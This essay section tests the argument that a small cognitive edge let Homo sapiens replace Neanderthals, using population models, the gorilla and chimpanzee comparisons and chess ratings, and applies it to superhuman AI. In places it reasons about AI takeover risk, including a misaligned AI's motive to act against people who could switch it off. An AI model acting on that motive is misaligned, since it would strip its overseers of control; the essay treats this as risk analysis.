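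Archaeology can rule out a very large gap, because Neanderthals planned hunts, made glue and cared about pigment. But it can't detect a gap of 2 IQ points, or even of 10. What people make depends on what they need and, as in Tasmania, on how many others they can learn from, and only some of it survives. Villa and Roebroeks's conclusion that nobody has shown Neanderthals to be inferior is therefore well supported, but archaeological evidence can't establish that the two species were equal.

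### Inferring the gap from the outcome

Many claims about Neanderthal minds rely heavily on the fact that the Neanderthals disappeared. The reasoning, rarely spelled out, is circular. It treats the replacement of Neanderthals by *Homo sapiens* as evidence that *Homo sapiens* were cleverer, then uses that cleverness to explain the replacement.

The low opinion of Neanderthals is older than any evidence about how they disappeared. In 1857, two years before Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, the anatomist Hermann Schaaffhausen examined the skull from the Neander Valley and placed it at a "low stage of development". When researchers later learned that Neanderthals had died out, this seemed to confirm his judgement. The comparison with Upper Palaeolithic toolkits depends even more on who survived, because only *Homo sapiens* had descendants whose later inventions could count in their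 favour.

Someone who already believes that the cleverer population usually wins can reasonably take the Neanderthals' disappearance as a sign that they were less clever. But it would be circular for that person to then use the Neanderthals as evidence that the cleverer population usually wins.

This is a problem for the small-edge argument, which uses the Neanderthals to show what a gap in intelligence does. Its estimate of the gap therefore has to come from evidence other than the replacement. Ogihara partly avoids the objection because he measured a difference in anatomy. The objection applies more strongly to his claim that a complete explanation of the disappearance must include a gap in intelligence. If the anatomy predicts only a very small difference in intelligence, the claim that this difference was necessary rests on the disappearance.

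A larger population could have absorbed the Neanderthals whether or not the two groups differed in ability. Someone who infers from absorption that their minds were equal, and then cites that equality as proof that intelligence played no part, makes the same mistake in reverse.

The anatomical estimate avoids the circularity in both directions because the regression linking brain regions to test scores uses only living people. That is the best reason to start from 0.14 SD, even though the underlying measurements capture very little of what makes one mind more capable than another.

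## Whether a small edge could replace a population in the time available

Ogihara disagrees with Schoenemann's team about whether a slight difference in ability had time to matter. Schoenemann's team inferred from brain anatomy a cognitive gap of at most 0.14 SD. We can calculate how big an advantage *Homo sapiens* would have needed to replace Neanderthals in the time available, and how much a gap of that size would have had to contribute.

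### How an edge adds up

Suppose two populations live off the same game and plants. With plenty of food, one would multiply by e^a in each generation and the other by e^b. As the land fills up, crowding slows both by the same amount, *c*, so they actually multiply by e^(a − c) and e^(b − c). Dividing one by the other removes *c*. The ratio between the two populations therefore multiplies by e^(a − b) in every generation, however crowded the land is. The difference a − b is the selective advantage, *s*, so after *t* generations

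ratio = starting ratio × e^(s × t).

When *s* is small, e^s is almost exactly 1 + *s*, so an *s* of 0.01 is an edge of 1% per generation.

Because *c* cancels, the slower-growing population's share can shrink even when the land is full and the total number of people stays the same for thousands of years. Any edge that lasts ends in replacement, and its size determines only how long that takes.

Ecologists call this the competitive exclusion principle. *Neanderthal coexistence with Homo sapiens in Europe* (Vidal-Cordasco and colleagues, 2023) explains that complete competitors cannot coexist over the long term, but species that compete less completely can if the balance of food and niches is right. *Neanderthal Extinction by Competitive Exclusion* (Banks, d'Errico and colleagues, 2008) combined dated sites with climate simulations and found that Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* exploited similar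 niches. The formula is therefore a reasonable starting point, although Neanderthals with some food source of their own could have survived much longer than it predicts.

The usual estimate is that Neanderthals and Homo sapiens overlapped in Europe for 2,600 to 5,400 years, or 104 to 216 generations of 25 years. A 1% edge per generation would multiply the ratio of Homo sapiens to Neanderthals by only 2.8 in 104 generations and by 8.7 in 216. If the two populations had started equal, Neanderthals would still have made up between a tenth and a quarter of Europe's population at the end. Reaching a ratio of 1000:1 would take about 17,000 years.

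A ratio of 1,000 *Homo sapiens* to each Neanderthal can reasonably be treated as disappearance. Estimates of the Neanderthal population run from 5,000 to 70,000, and if the two species together numbered that many, this ratio would leave between 5 and 70 Neanderthals. The natural logarithm of 1,000 is 6.9, so going from 1:1 to 1000:1 requires *s* × *t* to equal 6.9. That requires an *s* of 3.2% over 216 generations, or 6.6% over 104.

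The required advantage depends heavily on the starting date. The overlap of 1,400 to 2,900 years in France and northern Spain allows only 56 to 116 generations, which would require an advantage of 6% to 12%. If the evidence from the *Homo sapiens* tooth at Mandrin is sound, the overlap grows to 14,000 years and the required advantage falls to 1.2%. But the formula applies only while the two populations are competing, and Neanderthals returned to Mandrin, so any edge the early *Homo sapiens* there had did not last.

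### What the brain gap would have to be worth

If the whole advantage came from a gap of 0.14 SD, dividing 3.2% and 6.6% by 0.14 gives the value of one full SD of ability. It comes to between 23% and 47% more surviving offspring. In a stable population, where the average couple raises two children to adulthood, couples 1 SD above average would have to raise about 2.5 to 2.9. The answer depends on how many people each side started with:

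| Ratio of *Homo sapiens* to Neanderthals, start to end | Advantage needed per generation | Value of each SD of ability |
|---|---|---|
| 10:1 to 1000:1 | 2.1–4.4% | 15–32% |
| 1:1 to 1000:1 | 3.2–6.6% | 23–47% |
| 1:10 to 1000:1 | 4.3–8.9% | 30–63% |

Biologists measure the same quantity in wild animals and plants and call it a selection gradient, the proportional change in offspring or survival that goes with a 1 SD difference in a trait. In 2001 Kingsolver and colleagues reviewed 63 such studies. According to *Trade‐off between fecundity and survival generates stabilizing selection on gall size*, a study of the swellings that insects cause on plants, the review found that selection was typically weak, with a long tail of strong cases. The gall study's own gradient was 0.74, more than four times the review's average, so that average was about 0.18 or less.

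Selection worth 23% per SD would thus be somewhat stronger than average, and 47% would be strong, but both are on record. *Evolutionary stasis of a heritable morphological trait in a wild fish population* reports a gradient of 0.23 for body size in female Atlantic salmon. Even selection of 18% per SD, acting on a gap of 0.14 SD, would give *Homo sapiens* an edge of 2.5% and raise its ratio to Neanderthals from 1:1 to between 14:1 and 230:1 in the time available. Schoenemann's team is right that the time was short, but a slight gap could still account for most of the replacement if selection favored ability as strongly as the average trait in that review.

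There are good reasons to think the edge did not raise reproductive success that much. Many field studies measure only one part of success, such as litter size, and selection on one part can look stronger than selection over a whole life. *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (2025) uses estimates from 2,720 populations, rescaled so that nearly all of them lie below 1, with a typical value of about 0.08. The fitted curve puts about 18% of populations above 0.23 and 6% above 0.47, though the rescaling makes the comparison rough.

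A trait and success may also be linked because something else affects both. *The 'algebra of evolution'* reports a selection gradient of 0.108 for body mass in a wild bird population. When the effects of genes and surroundings were estimated separately, the genetic part was −0.025 and the environmental part was 0.137, as one would expect if birds in good conditions were both heavier and more likely to survive. The estimates are too uncertain to prove that the two parts differ. But a lasting difference between two species would probably be genetic, and genetic selection may be much weaker than the raw figures.

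An even stronger objection is that such large rewards for ability would have made both species cleverer very quickly. Breeders predict the change in a trait per generation by multiplying the gradient by the trait's heritability, the share of its variation that parents pass on genetically. Even if the heritability of ability was only 0.1, a gradient of 23% per SD would raise average ability by 0.023 SD per generation, or about 5 SD (74 IQ points) over 216 generations. Six generations would be enough to gain as much as the whole gap between the two species. Nothing in the skulls or the archaeology suggests an increase on that scale. The benefit of ability to the individual was therefore probably far below 23%, or else ability was hardly heritable, in which case a lasting gap between the species would be hard to explain.

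### If the edge worked through groups

This objection is much weaker if people shared the benefits of ability. When one person in a band works out a better way to sew a coat, everyone in the band can wear one, so the inventor won't necessarily have more children than the others. Some bands would then do better than others, with little selection for cleverness within each band.

Band averages vary less than individual scores, because high and low scores average out. For bands of 50 unrelated people, the averages have an SD 1/√50, or 0.14, times the SD among individuals. A gap of 0.14 SD between individuals is therefore a full SD between bands. With that gap, a *Homo sapiens* band of 50 would have a higher average than a Neanderthal band of 50 about 76% of the time, compared with 54% for individuals. For bands of 20, the size that Longrich estimates for Neanderthals, the figure is 67%. Real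 bands include relatives, who resemble each other, so their averages vary more and the percentages for bands are too high.

Even if the advantage worked through groups, *Homo sapiens* still needed an overall edge of 3.2% to 6.6% per generation, but it is easier to see how a small cognitive gap could produce that edge. With bands of 50, each SD of difference between bands must add 3.2% to 6.6%, compared with 23% to 47% for each SD of difference between individuals.

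But the speed at which bands replace one another limits the advantage *s*. Suppose the species differed only in how often their bands died out, and any surviving band was equally likely to take over an empty territory. Then *s* would be the difference between the two extinction rates. Kolodny and Feldman (2017), in *A parsimonious neutral model suggests Neanderthal replacement was determined by migration*, cite rates of group replacement between 2% and 30% per generation in recent traditional societies. If 2% of Neanderthal bands died out per generation, *s* could be at most 2%, even if no *Homo sapiens* bands died out, and replacement would take too long. If 30% did, *Homo sapiens* bands would need an extinction rate of about 23% to 27%, which is more plausible. The recent groups were mostly settled farmers living in groups of hundreds or thousands, so nobody knows which end of the range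 applies to ice-age hunters.

### Models in which *Homo sapiens* had an advantage

The archaeologist Ezra Zubrow was among the first to model the replacement, in a 1989 chapter called *The demographic modelling of Neanderthal extinction*. He argued that a small difference in mortality could have been enough. For example, if 50 in every 100 children of one group reach adulthood but only 48 in the other, the first group grows about 4% per generation relative to the second. The ratio between them then goes from 1:1 to 1000:1 in about 4,200 years, which would fit within the period when the two populations overlapped.

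*Living on the edge* (Degioanni, Bonenfant and colleagues, 2019) simulated Neanderthals by themselves, with slightly lower survival or fertility. Reducing the survival of the youngest children by less than 1.5% led to extinction in under 2,000 years, and reducing it by 0.4% did so in 10,000. An 8% lower fertility rate led to extinction within 4,000 years, according to Scimex's *Did declining fertility wipe out the Neanderthals?*. But if diseases caught from *Homo sapiens* had cut infant survival by 10%, the Neanderthals would have vanished much faster than the archaeological record suggests.

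Zubrow's approach takes the difference in mortality as given. Gilpin, Feldman and Aoki (2016), in *An ecocultural model predicts Neanderthal extinction through competition with modern humans*, tried to explain where an advantage might come from. They used the Lotka–Volterra equations, the standard description of two competing species. Each species has a carrying capacity, *K*, which is the number of people the land could feed if that species had it to itself. When both eat exactly the same things, the one with the higher *K* wins. Once *Homo sapiens* had filled the land to their own capacity, Neanderthal numbers would change at the rate

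r × (1 − K(*Homo sapiens*) / K(Neanderthal)),

where *r* is how fast Neanderthals would multiply with plenty of food. The result is negative whenever *Homo sapiens* have the higher capacity.

Models based on living hunter-gatherers give an *r* of about 0.8% a year, or about 20% per generation, when nothing holds the population back. At that rate, *Homo sapiens* would have had to support 16% to 33% more people on the same land to shrink the Neanderthal population by 3.2% to 6.6% per generation. Denser populations, better food storage or smaller bodies could all do that.

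Gilpin and colleagues also let the level of culture vary, with more know-how raising the carrying capacity. Phys.org's *Model suggests Neanderthal extinction occurred due to human cultural superiority* (2016) describes a feedback loop in which a more advanced group becomes more dominant and its cultural lead then grows. Popular Archaeology reports that a small *Homo sapiens* population could completely displace a larger Neanderthal one if its cultural advantage was large enough. That condition weakens the model's support for the small-edge argument, because the feedback has to start from a substantial lead when the newcomers are outnumbered. Kolodny and Feldman describe the model as showing that cultural differences alone could have given *Homo sapiens* a critical edge, without any difference in minds.

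Phys.org adds that it is unclear why Neanderthals would not simply have copied the better techniques. Kolodny and Feldman argue that if a superior culture had carried *Homo sapiens* out of Africa and into Europe, archaeologists should find the same kinds of tools at sites along the route, and there is no clear evidence of that. In the Levant, the eastern Mediterranean region through which *Homo sapiens* travelled, the two species' tools from just before the replacement are indistinguishable. Kolodny and Feldman suggest that the burst of new art and tools in Europe may have resulted from the encounter rather than caused it.

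In *Quantifying the potential causes of Neanderthal extinction* (2020), the climate scientist Axel Timmermann simulated how Neanderthals and *Homo sapiens* spread, competed and interbred as the climate changed abruptly, and varied how much each factor mattered. The simulations produced a realistic extinction only if *Homo sapiens* were considerably better at exploiting scarce food. Abrupt climate change was not a major cause across the whole range, although it could matter in places. If a slight mental edge caused the extinction, it would have had to produce a considerable advantage in finding food, and Timmermann's model does not explain how.

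### Models in which neither species had an advantage

Kolodny and Feldman asked whether *Homo sapiens* needed any advantage to replace Neanderthals. In their model, neither species has one. At each step, one band dies out at random, and a copy of another band in the same region, chosen without regard to species, takes over its territory. Occasionally a *Homo sapiens* band arrives from Africa and gets the same chance as any other.

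In this model the Neanderthals always disappear eventually, because migrants from Africa replace any *Homo sapiens* that chance wipes out in Europe, but nobody replaces the Neanderthals. Kolodny and Feldman also tested a version in which Neanderthals migrate into Africa at the same rate. The odds then favoured the species from the larger region by roughly the square of the ratio of population sizes, so a population three times larger would win about nine times as often.

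The difficulty is whether replacement could happen fast enough. Kolodny and Feldman rejected their model whenever the real overlap was shorter than 95% of the simulated ones. With 100 bands of 50 people in Europe, the model passed as long as each territory had more than a 5% chance of changing hands per generation, or more than once every 500 years on average. But this main test assumed an overlap of 12,000 years, or 480 generations, over which a 5% chance gives about 24 changes of hands per territory. Fitting the same 24 changes into the overlap of 104 to 216 generations requires a chance of 11% to 23% per generation.

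The time one species takes to replace the other completely by drift grows in proportion to the number of bands. With 500 bands, each territory would have to change hands about 120 times. Over the longer overlap, each territory would need a 56% chance of changing hands per generation, and over the shorter one, 120 changes would be impossible. Neutral replacement can therefore fit the dates only if very few bands lived in Europe and they replaced one another often.

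Amadei, Lin and Fattorini (2025), in *A simple analytical model for Neanderthal disappearance due to genetic dilution*, modelled absorption instead. In their model, *Homo sapiens* repeatedly move into Neanderthal tribes and have children there, and neither species has any advantage. If newcomers make up a share χ of the breeding adults each time, the share of Neanderthal genes falls to (1 − χ)^j after *j* rounds of immigration. The abstract reports almost complete genetic replacement over 10,000 to 30,000 years, but Amadei and colleagues chose that range because they thought it matched the period of coexistence, then calculated that χ would have to be between 0.8% and 8%.

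The formula also gives the immigration needed for a shorter overlap. To reach the target of 99% of people carrying only *Homo sapiens* versions of a given gene, newcomers would have to replace 5% to 10% of every tribe's breeding adults every 50 years for the whole 2,600 to 5,400 years. That is 2.5% to 5% per generation, about the same as the selective advantage in the growth-ratio calculation. Steady immigration of 3% per generation shrinks the Neanderthal share about as fast as a 3% selective advantage does.

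Such heavy immigration should have left clear signs in Neanderthal DNA. Halfway through the process, the average member of a Neanderthal tribe would have had only 7% Neanderthal genes. Yet none of the 16 late Neanderthals whose nuclear DNA has been sequenced had a recent *Homo sapiens* ancestor. Amadei and colleagues reply that anyone geneticists can identify as Neanderthal from that stage would come from the rare communities that had escaped mixing. Finding one or two unmixed Neanderthals would be unsurprising, but finding that all 16 were unmixed is harder to explain, unless the mixed people lived where nobody has recovered DNA.

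In a third group of simulations, the Neanderthals had no rivals at all. Vaesen, Scherjon and colleagues (2019), in *Inbreeding, Allee effects and stochasticity*, used software that conservationists use to predict whether an endangered species will survive. They gave the Neanderthals the birth and death rates of living hunter-gatherers and ran each simulation for 10,000 years, ten times per setting, with three sources of trouble:

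- Inbreeding, which at the levels of harm found in living people threatened only populations of about 50.
- Allee effects, the difficulties of finding mates and help when people are thinly spread. If these stretched the average gap between a woman's births from three years to four, a population of 1,000 died out in all ten runs. Living hunter-gatherers have gaps of 2.3 to 5.4 years.
- Chance variation in births, deaths and the numbers of boys and girls. With an average gap of 3.6 years, a population of 1,000 died out in at least one run in ten.

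The model's Neanderthals were the mental equals of *Homo sapiens*, and many died out anyway. But the model doesn't explain why Neanderthals disappeared just after *Homo sapiens* arrived. They had lived in Eurasia for some 300,000 years, as Timmermann points out in Archaeology's *Computer Model Simulates Neanderthal Extinction Scenarios* (2020). If their extinction was equally likely at any time, the chance of it falling in a particular 5,000-year period is about one in 60. Vaesen and colleagues suggest that *Homo sapiens* hastened the process without outcompeting anyone, by settling between Neanderthal bands and cutting them off from one another. That would explain the timing, but it would also mean that the extinction wasn't due to bad luck alone.

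### What the short overlap rules out

The dates are evidence against an edge of 1% or less per generation, which would need 17,000 years or more to take the ratio of Homo sapiens to Neanderthals from 1:1 to 1000:1. They are also evidence against neutral replacement, unless bands were few and short-lived or immigration was heavy. The Neanderthals disappeared so quickly that something must have reduced their population by several per cent per generation.

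Shultz, Montrey and Shultz (2019), in *Comparing fitness and drift explanations of Neanderthal replacement*, reached a similar view from their own simulations. They compared replacement through an advantage with replacement through chance, looking at the starting conditions each requires, how reliably it happens, how long it takes and how the two populations rise and fall. They found that the archaeological and genetic evidence fit an advantage far better.

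Kolodny and Feldman answer the last of those points. If *Homo sapiens* had a strong and constant advantage, their population should have grown almost without interruption once they had a foothold. A rise followed by a collapse would then be extremely unlikely, but it happens fairly often when chance determines the outcome. The people of Ranis and Zlatý kůň left no detectable descendants, and *Homo sapiens* may have come and gone at Mandrin. These failures are hard to reconcile with an edge of several per cent in every place and century. But the argument applies only to a collapse that follows a rise to a substantial share of the population, and the few Ranis people may never have got that far. A new population can also die out in a cold spell whether or not it has an advantage over its neighbours.

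Chance also matters more when few people are involved. Kolodny and Feldman calculate that across Europe as a whole, an advantage of 0.01% or less would have made almost no difference. Where only hundreds or thousands of people met, the same could be true of an advantage of 0.1% or even 1%. An advantage of 3% to 7% is larger than that, so the group that had it would usually have prevailed.

Several weaker forces could also have added up to the same total. Once *Homo sapiens* were in the majority, a 2% edge combined with immigrants replacing 2% of the population per generation would have reduced the Neanderthals about as fast as a 4% edge. Amadei and colleagues add that any advantage for *Homo sapiens* would speed up the genetic dilution they describe. If several forces combined, each SD of ability would not need to have been worth as much. For example, if half of a 3.2% advantage came from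 immigration and the gap was 0.14 SD, each SD would need to have been worth 11%, not 23%.

### An advantage in numbers need not be an advantage in minds

In all these models, the advantage is a number that stands for extra births, fewer deaths or more arrivals, and the same number could have very different causes. Timmermann's list of possible causes includes better hunting techniques, stronger immune systems and higher birth rates, and only the first has much to do with thinking. A 2025 preprint, *Inter-band connectivity and climate shaped Neanderthal extinction and Homo sapiens’ dispersal*, credits the links between bands, which fits the shared-knowledge explanation.

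Some differences that would be enough to replace the Neanderthals are so ordinary that few people would call them superiority. If *Homo sapiens* women had a child every 36 months on average and Neanderthal women every 37 to 39 months, with everything else equal, *Homo sapiens* would have an advantage of 3.2% to 6.6%. The same would be true if Neanderthals needed 16% to 33% more food and the same land therefore fed correspondingly fewer of them.

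The models would represent a cognitive edge, like other advantages, as a difference in births, deaths or carrying capacity. They can show that a difference of a few per cent per generation was enough for replacement, but not what caused it.

The rival causes are also very difficult to measure directly. Vaesen and colleagues cite an estimate that Neanderthal women had children about three years apart, the same as the average for living hunter-gatherers. This suggests similar birth rates, but a researcher would have to know the interval to within a month or so to rule out a difference large enough to explain the Neanderthals' replacement.

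## Whether a result at a small gap predicts the result at a large one

Even if Ogihara is right that a slight cognitive gap decided the replacement of Neanderthals, the small-edge argument still requires extrapolating from a gap of about 2 IQ points to the gap between people and a superhuman AI. Pharmacologists would approach this with a response curve, which graphs a drug's effect at each dose. Here the dose is the cognitive gap and the effect is the selective advantage *s*.

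The Neanderthals supply one point on that graph. The anatomical estimate of the gap is 0.14 SD, and an advantage of about 5% per generation (3.2% to 6.6%) is needed to fit the dates.

### Three curves through one point

Many different curves pass through a single point. Three simple ones are:

- Steady growth, in which every extra SD adds the same amount. If 0.14 SD brings 5%, a full SD brings 36%.
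- A threshold, in which the gap makes no difference until it reaches a certain size, say 0.1 SD, and every gap beyond that brings the same 5%. There could be another threshold further up, where the advantage jumps again.
- Levelling off, in which the advantage climbs quickly and then flattens. One formula that does this is *s* = 6% × *g* / (*g* + 0.028), where *g* is the gap in SD. The advantage then never exceeds 6%.

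| Cognitive gap | Steady growth | Threshold | Levelling off |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.07 SD | 2.5% | 0% | 4.3% |
| 0.14 SD | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 1.4 SD | 50% | 5%, unless there is a higher threshold | 5.9% |

The curves are invented, but all of them fit the Neanderthals equally well. They give different results for a gap ten times larger. If that gap gives a 50% advantage, going from equal numbers to 1,000 *Homo sapiens* for each Neanderthal takes about 350 years. With the threshold it takes about 3,500 years, the same as for the small gap, and with levelling off it takes about 2,900. Only data on replacements at other gaps of known size could show which curve is right, and nobody has such data.

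The complete replacement of Neanderthals doesn't help predict the result at a larger gap, because any lasting advantage ends in replacement. The speed of the replacement is better evidence, but it gives only the 5% figure.

Each curve is plausible for some kinds of advantage. Steady growth fits if each bit of extra know-how feeds a few more people. A threshold fits skills that people either have or lack, such as making a boat that can cross a strait. Yudkowsky gives an example that fits levelling off, in which a hunter who can already outwit a deer gains little from outwitting it more thoroughly. He also mentions sexual selection, where someone with a tiny lead can have a great many children if everybody wants the partner who seems cleverest. He points out that this kind of advantage would not carry over to a machine trying to solve a scientific problem, because being only slightly better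 at that brings no outsized reward.

### Why there are still gorillas

Bostrom's comparison with gorillas raises a puzzle for anyone who assumes that harm rises with the cognitive gap. Neanderthals, our nearest equals, are extinct, while gorillas, chimpanzees, bonobos and orangutans survive even though they lag much further behind *Homo sapiens*.

The likeliest explanation is that the apes needed different things. In the Lotka–Volterra equations, the species with the higher carrying capacity, *K*, always wins if both eat exactly the same food. When their needs overlap only partly, the growth rate of the few remaining Neanderthals becomes

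r × (1 − α × K(*Homo sapiens*) / K(Neanderthal)),

where α is the overlap. An α of 1 means that each extra *Homo sapiens* takes as much from the Neanderthals as an extra Neanderthal would, and an α of 0 means that the two species never compete. The less capable species survives as long as its rival's carrying capacity is less than 1/α times its own.

A species needs at least twice its rival's capacity to wipe it out if their overlap is 0.5, and at least ten times if the overlap is 0.1. A small lead can therefore do more harm to a species that hunts the same animals than a large lead can to one that eats leaves.

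The same formula explains why the apes are in trouble now. Farming and industry have raised the human population more than a thousandfold, from perhaps a few million to over eight billion. With a lead that large, an overlap of one part in a thousand is enough to threaten the apes. People rarely compete with gorillas for food, but they clear forests for timber, crops and mines, and conservationists class all non-human great apes as endangered or critically endangered. The apes' survival now depends partly on people choosing to protect them.

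So the harm depends on both the gap and the overlap, and close relatives usually have a small gap and a large overlap. Machines have different needs from ours. They don't need food, but they use land, metals, water and a great deal of electricity. On this model, a modest population of machines could coexist with people with little conflict, but an enormous one could crowd people out even if each machine took very little of what they need.

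People would be more like Neanderthals than gorillas in one respect, because they could threaten an AI in a way that gorillas cannot threaten humans. They could switch it off or build a rival to it, which gives a misaligned AI a reason to act against them that has nothing to do with food or land.

### The step from chimpanzees to people

The gap between chimpanzees and people is the obvious place to look for evidence about larger gaps. People who worry about AI often cite it because human brains are only three or four times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet people have been to the Moon. Bostrom and Yudkowsky both take this as a sign that fairly small changes to a brain can produce very large gains in ability.

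This claim is about how much ability comes from a given change in the brain, whereas the curves above are about how much advantage comes from a given difference in ability. An AI company would care about both, since it improves its models in steps and wants to know what effect each step will have.

Yudkowsky argues that the fossil record shows no sign of diminishing returns. He reasons that if each improvement had been much harder than the last, evolution should have needed something like ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, and it didn't. He admits that this is hard to quantify.

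Yudkowsky also argues from the brain's energy use, which is about 20% of the body's total. Suppose a mutation lets the brain do the same thinking on 19%. If extra thinking adds little to fitness, selection should favor saving the energy, and the brain should shrink. Hominin brains grew instead. Yudkowsky concludes that better design made extra brain tissue more worthwhile, so extra thinking must have improved fitness.

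Finally, he argues that if returns did fall off steeply, the leading species would slow down and several others would nearly catch up. Millions of species are poisonous, and none dominates by being far better at it than the rest. But one species does dominate at thinking, which suggests to him that the leader did not slow down.

If the cognitive gap was small, then *Homo sapiens* did have a competitor of nearly equal ability until about 40,000 years ago. Yudkowsky could reply that Neanderthals inherited most of their abilities from the ancestor they shared with us, so they had not caught up from behind. That seems right, but it means that our species only recently became the only one capable of advanced thinking, and that it may have done so without its individuals being much smarter than Neanderthals.

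### A gain that happens only once

The opposing view is that people are far ahead of chimpanzees because our ancestors gained abilities that can only be gained once. Vinding, in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, describes two such "zero-to-one" differences. People use symbolic language and improve on the tools their ancestors left them, while chimpanzees do neither. Vinding notes that individual chimpanzees nonetheless have better working memory than people and can beat them at some video games, including ones with complex mazes.

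He also points out that most of the leap came long after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees. Early humans presumably had roughly the same potential to learn mathematics as we do, but they had nobody to teach them. The difference people now see between themselves and chimpanzees comes largely from thousands of years of accumulated culture. Going from no physics to physics happens only once, and an AI that predicted the movements of the planets slightly better than we do would be a much smaller improvement.

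According to a related idea in psychology, the cultural intelligence hypothesis, people are born with not much more general intelligence than chimpanzees but are far better at learning from one another, and what they learn makes them better at nearly everything else. In tests, chimpanzees come close to human infants at working memory and at understanding simple physical objects, but do much worse at learning by imitation. This suggests that AI has already made the leap, since language models are first trained on an enormous amount of human writing.

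Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, puts numbers on the idea. The "sharp left turn" is a hypothetical moment when an AI's abilities suddenly leap ahead of its makers' means of controlling it, and people who expect one often cite human evolution as a precedent. Pope's explanation of what happened to our ancestors has these steps:

1. If a brain adjusts itself twice a second for a generation of 20 years, it makes about 1.2 billion adjustments.
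2. Evolution makes one adjustment to the species in the same time, by changing which genes are common.
3. Without culture, death wipes out everything the brain learned, so only evolution's single adjustment survives.
4. With culture, some of the learning passes to the next generation. Even if only one part in 10,000 gets through, culture moves about 100,000 times faster than evolution.

The leap came from removing a severe bottleneck, and Pope sees no comparable bottleneck in AI. Companies put most of their computing power into one large training run, rather than training a model for billions of steps, deleting it and keeping a single small change. There is therefore no billionfold waste for a sudden breakthrough to eliminate.

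Pope does think that AI progress could become very fast, either because AIs help with AI research or because they seek out new training data for themselves. AIs were already doing a good deal of AI research by 2026, as the figures from Anthropic show, so the first route is open. He expects a smaller jump than the one culture gave our ancestors, and he expects researchers to be able to run experiments along the way. But his argument is about how suddenly a gap might appear, not what an AI could do once the gap was there.

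Yudkowsky had described the one-time argument ten years earlier, and he answered that humans may not have finished the transition. People talk and write, but they can't transfer a complete skill to each other or make a thousand copies of Einstein, so we could be only "1% over the threshold" for sharing knowledge. He also doubts that culture and individual ability can be separated, since chimpanzees who could transfer skills perfectly would probably still never understand linear algebra.

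He also offers a good reply for the other side, which is that going from no accumulation of knowledge to a little might matter far more than going from a little to a lot. In his example, a thousand beings that pass on 1% of what they know could outdo a hundred million that pass on nothing, but a thousand that pass on everything might still lose to a hundred million that pass on 1%. He answers that the printing press seems to have brought greater gains than writing or speech did, which would be odd if the first step mattered most.

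Our ancestors can't settle this, since there was only one such transition and both accounts fit it. Neanderthals don't help us choose between the accounts either. They made glue, planned hunts and learned skills from each other, so they were probably on our side of Vinding's line, at least for technology. If so, their replacement is evidence about two populations that had both crossed the line, while chimpanzees are evidence about a species that hasn't. An AI that had crossed another line, if there is one, would be different from both cases.

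### A footnote about Neanderthal brains

Neanderthals may have had larger brains than living people, and Yudkowsky concludes from this that there has been no strong pressure for bigger brains over very recent evolutionary history. In a footnote to his paper, he suggests that the benefit of extra thinking may have levelled off so much that brains began to shrink as they became more efficient. This would not mean that people were becoming stupider, only that a larger brain was no longer worth having, either because extra thinking no longer led to many more surviving children or because extra brain tissue no longer produced much more thinking.

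A reader objected that the argument is circular because the footnote uses brain size as evidence of how valuable thinking was, without any separate measure of fitness. The most important improvements in our lineage may also have had little to do with brain size.

The objection is only partly right. Yudkowsky assumes that brains settle at the size where a little more tissue would not be worth the energy. If so, a shrinking brain does show that the value of extra tissue has fallen. But the skulls provide no test of that assumption, and smaller bodies or difficult births could also have kept heads small. The evidence for shrinking is thin too, since the 2018 reconstructions showed no significant difference in total brain volume between Neanderthals and early *Homo sapiens*.

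If the footnote is correct, it counts against the small-edge argument, which needs a slight difference in ability to have led to many more surviving children. It would be much less relevant to machines, because the value of extra thinking would have levelled off for ice-age hunters, who could use it to hunt deer but not to design better microchips.

### Chess, where people have measured the gap

Chess players have an unusually good scale for large differences in skill. The Elo system gives each player a rating, and the difference between two ratings predicts the result. If the stronger player leads by *d* points, the expected score (counting a draw as half a win) is

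1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)).

A lead of 28 points gives an expected score of 54%, a lead of 400 gives 91%, and a lead of 800 gives 99%. The first 400 points add 41 percentage points to the expected score, and the next 400 add only 8. But the odds of winning grow tenfold with every 400 points, so the benefit of skill levels off when measured by expected score and grows steadily when measured by odds.

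Vinding uses chess to argue that the human range is wide. He puts a beginner's rating at about 300, an expert's at 2,000 to 2,199, and Magnus Carlsen's record at 2,882. He cites estimates that perfect play would rate about 3,600. Carlsen would then be about 700 points below perfect play and could expect to score 1.5 to 2% against a perfect player, while a beginner would be about 2,600 points below Carlsen. Computers took more than four decades, and a million times more computing power, to get from beating a novice to beating the world champion.

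Chess programs have since been rated above 3,600. CCRL (2026), a volunteer group that tests them, ranked Stockfish 17.1 first in its standard blitz list in May, at 3,792. Banks's *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)* lists Stockfish 18 at 4,093 in one variant with shuffled starting positions and 3,829 in another. Stockfish's developers say that version 18 gained up to 46 points over version 17, so there is still some room for improvement.

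The same program's ratings differ by 264 points because Elo measures a player only against others in the same pool, and these pools contain no people. Subtracting Carlsen's rating from an engine's therefore gives only a rough estimate of the gap. If the engine led by 910 points, Carlsen would score about one point in every 190 games. Vinding's main claim still holds, since a gap of 910 or even 1,200 points is less than half the gap between a beginner and Carlsen. But chess has a ceiling, because even a perfect player can't do better than win, and may only draw against good defence. Nobody knows whether the ceiling in science or politics, if there is one, is as close.

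### How much a head start is worth

Leela Chess Zero, another chess engine, has versions trained to play with a piece missing. Games against them measure how many resources it takes to make up for a large gap in skill, which ratings can't measure.

Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players at fast chess, tried three of these handicaps. Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura drew a match of "bullet" games, where players have about a minute each, when the engine started without its queen. He lost two matches of blitz, where players have a few minutes each, by 14–2 when the engine gave up a knight and by 9.5–4.5 when it gave up a rook. He lost the rook match even though he had White, and so the first move, in eight of the 14 games.

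With an extra knight against the chess engine Leela, the grandmaster Awonder Liang won one game, drew seven and lost six, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025). All six losses came in the ten games where each player had three minutes plus two seconds a move. The veteran grandmaster Joel Benjamin then played Leela with an extra knight in an eight-game match over three days, at a classical pace. He was leading 4–3 with one game to go, according to *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025).

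| Player | Head start | Pace | Result for the human |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nakamura | queen | bullet | drew the match |
| Nakamura | rook | blitz | lost 9.5–4.5 |
| Nakamura | knight | blitz | lost 14–2 |
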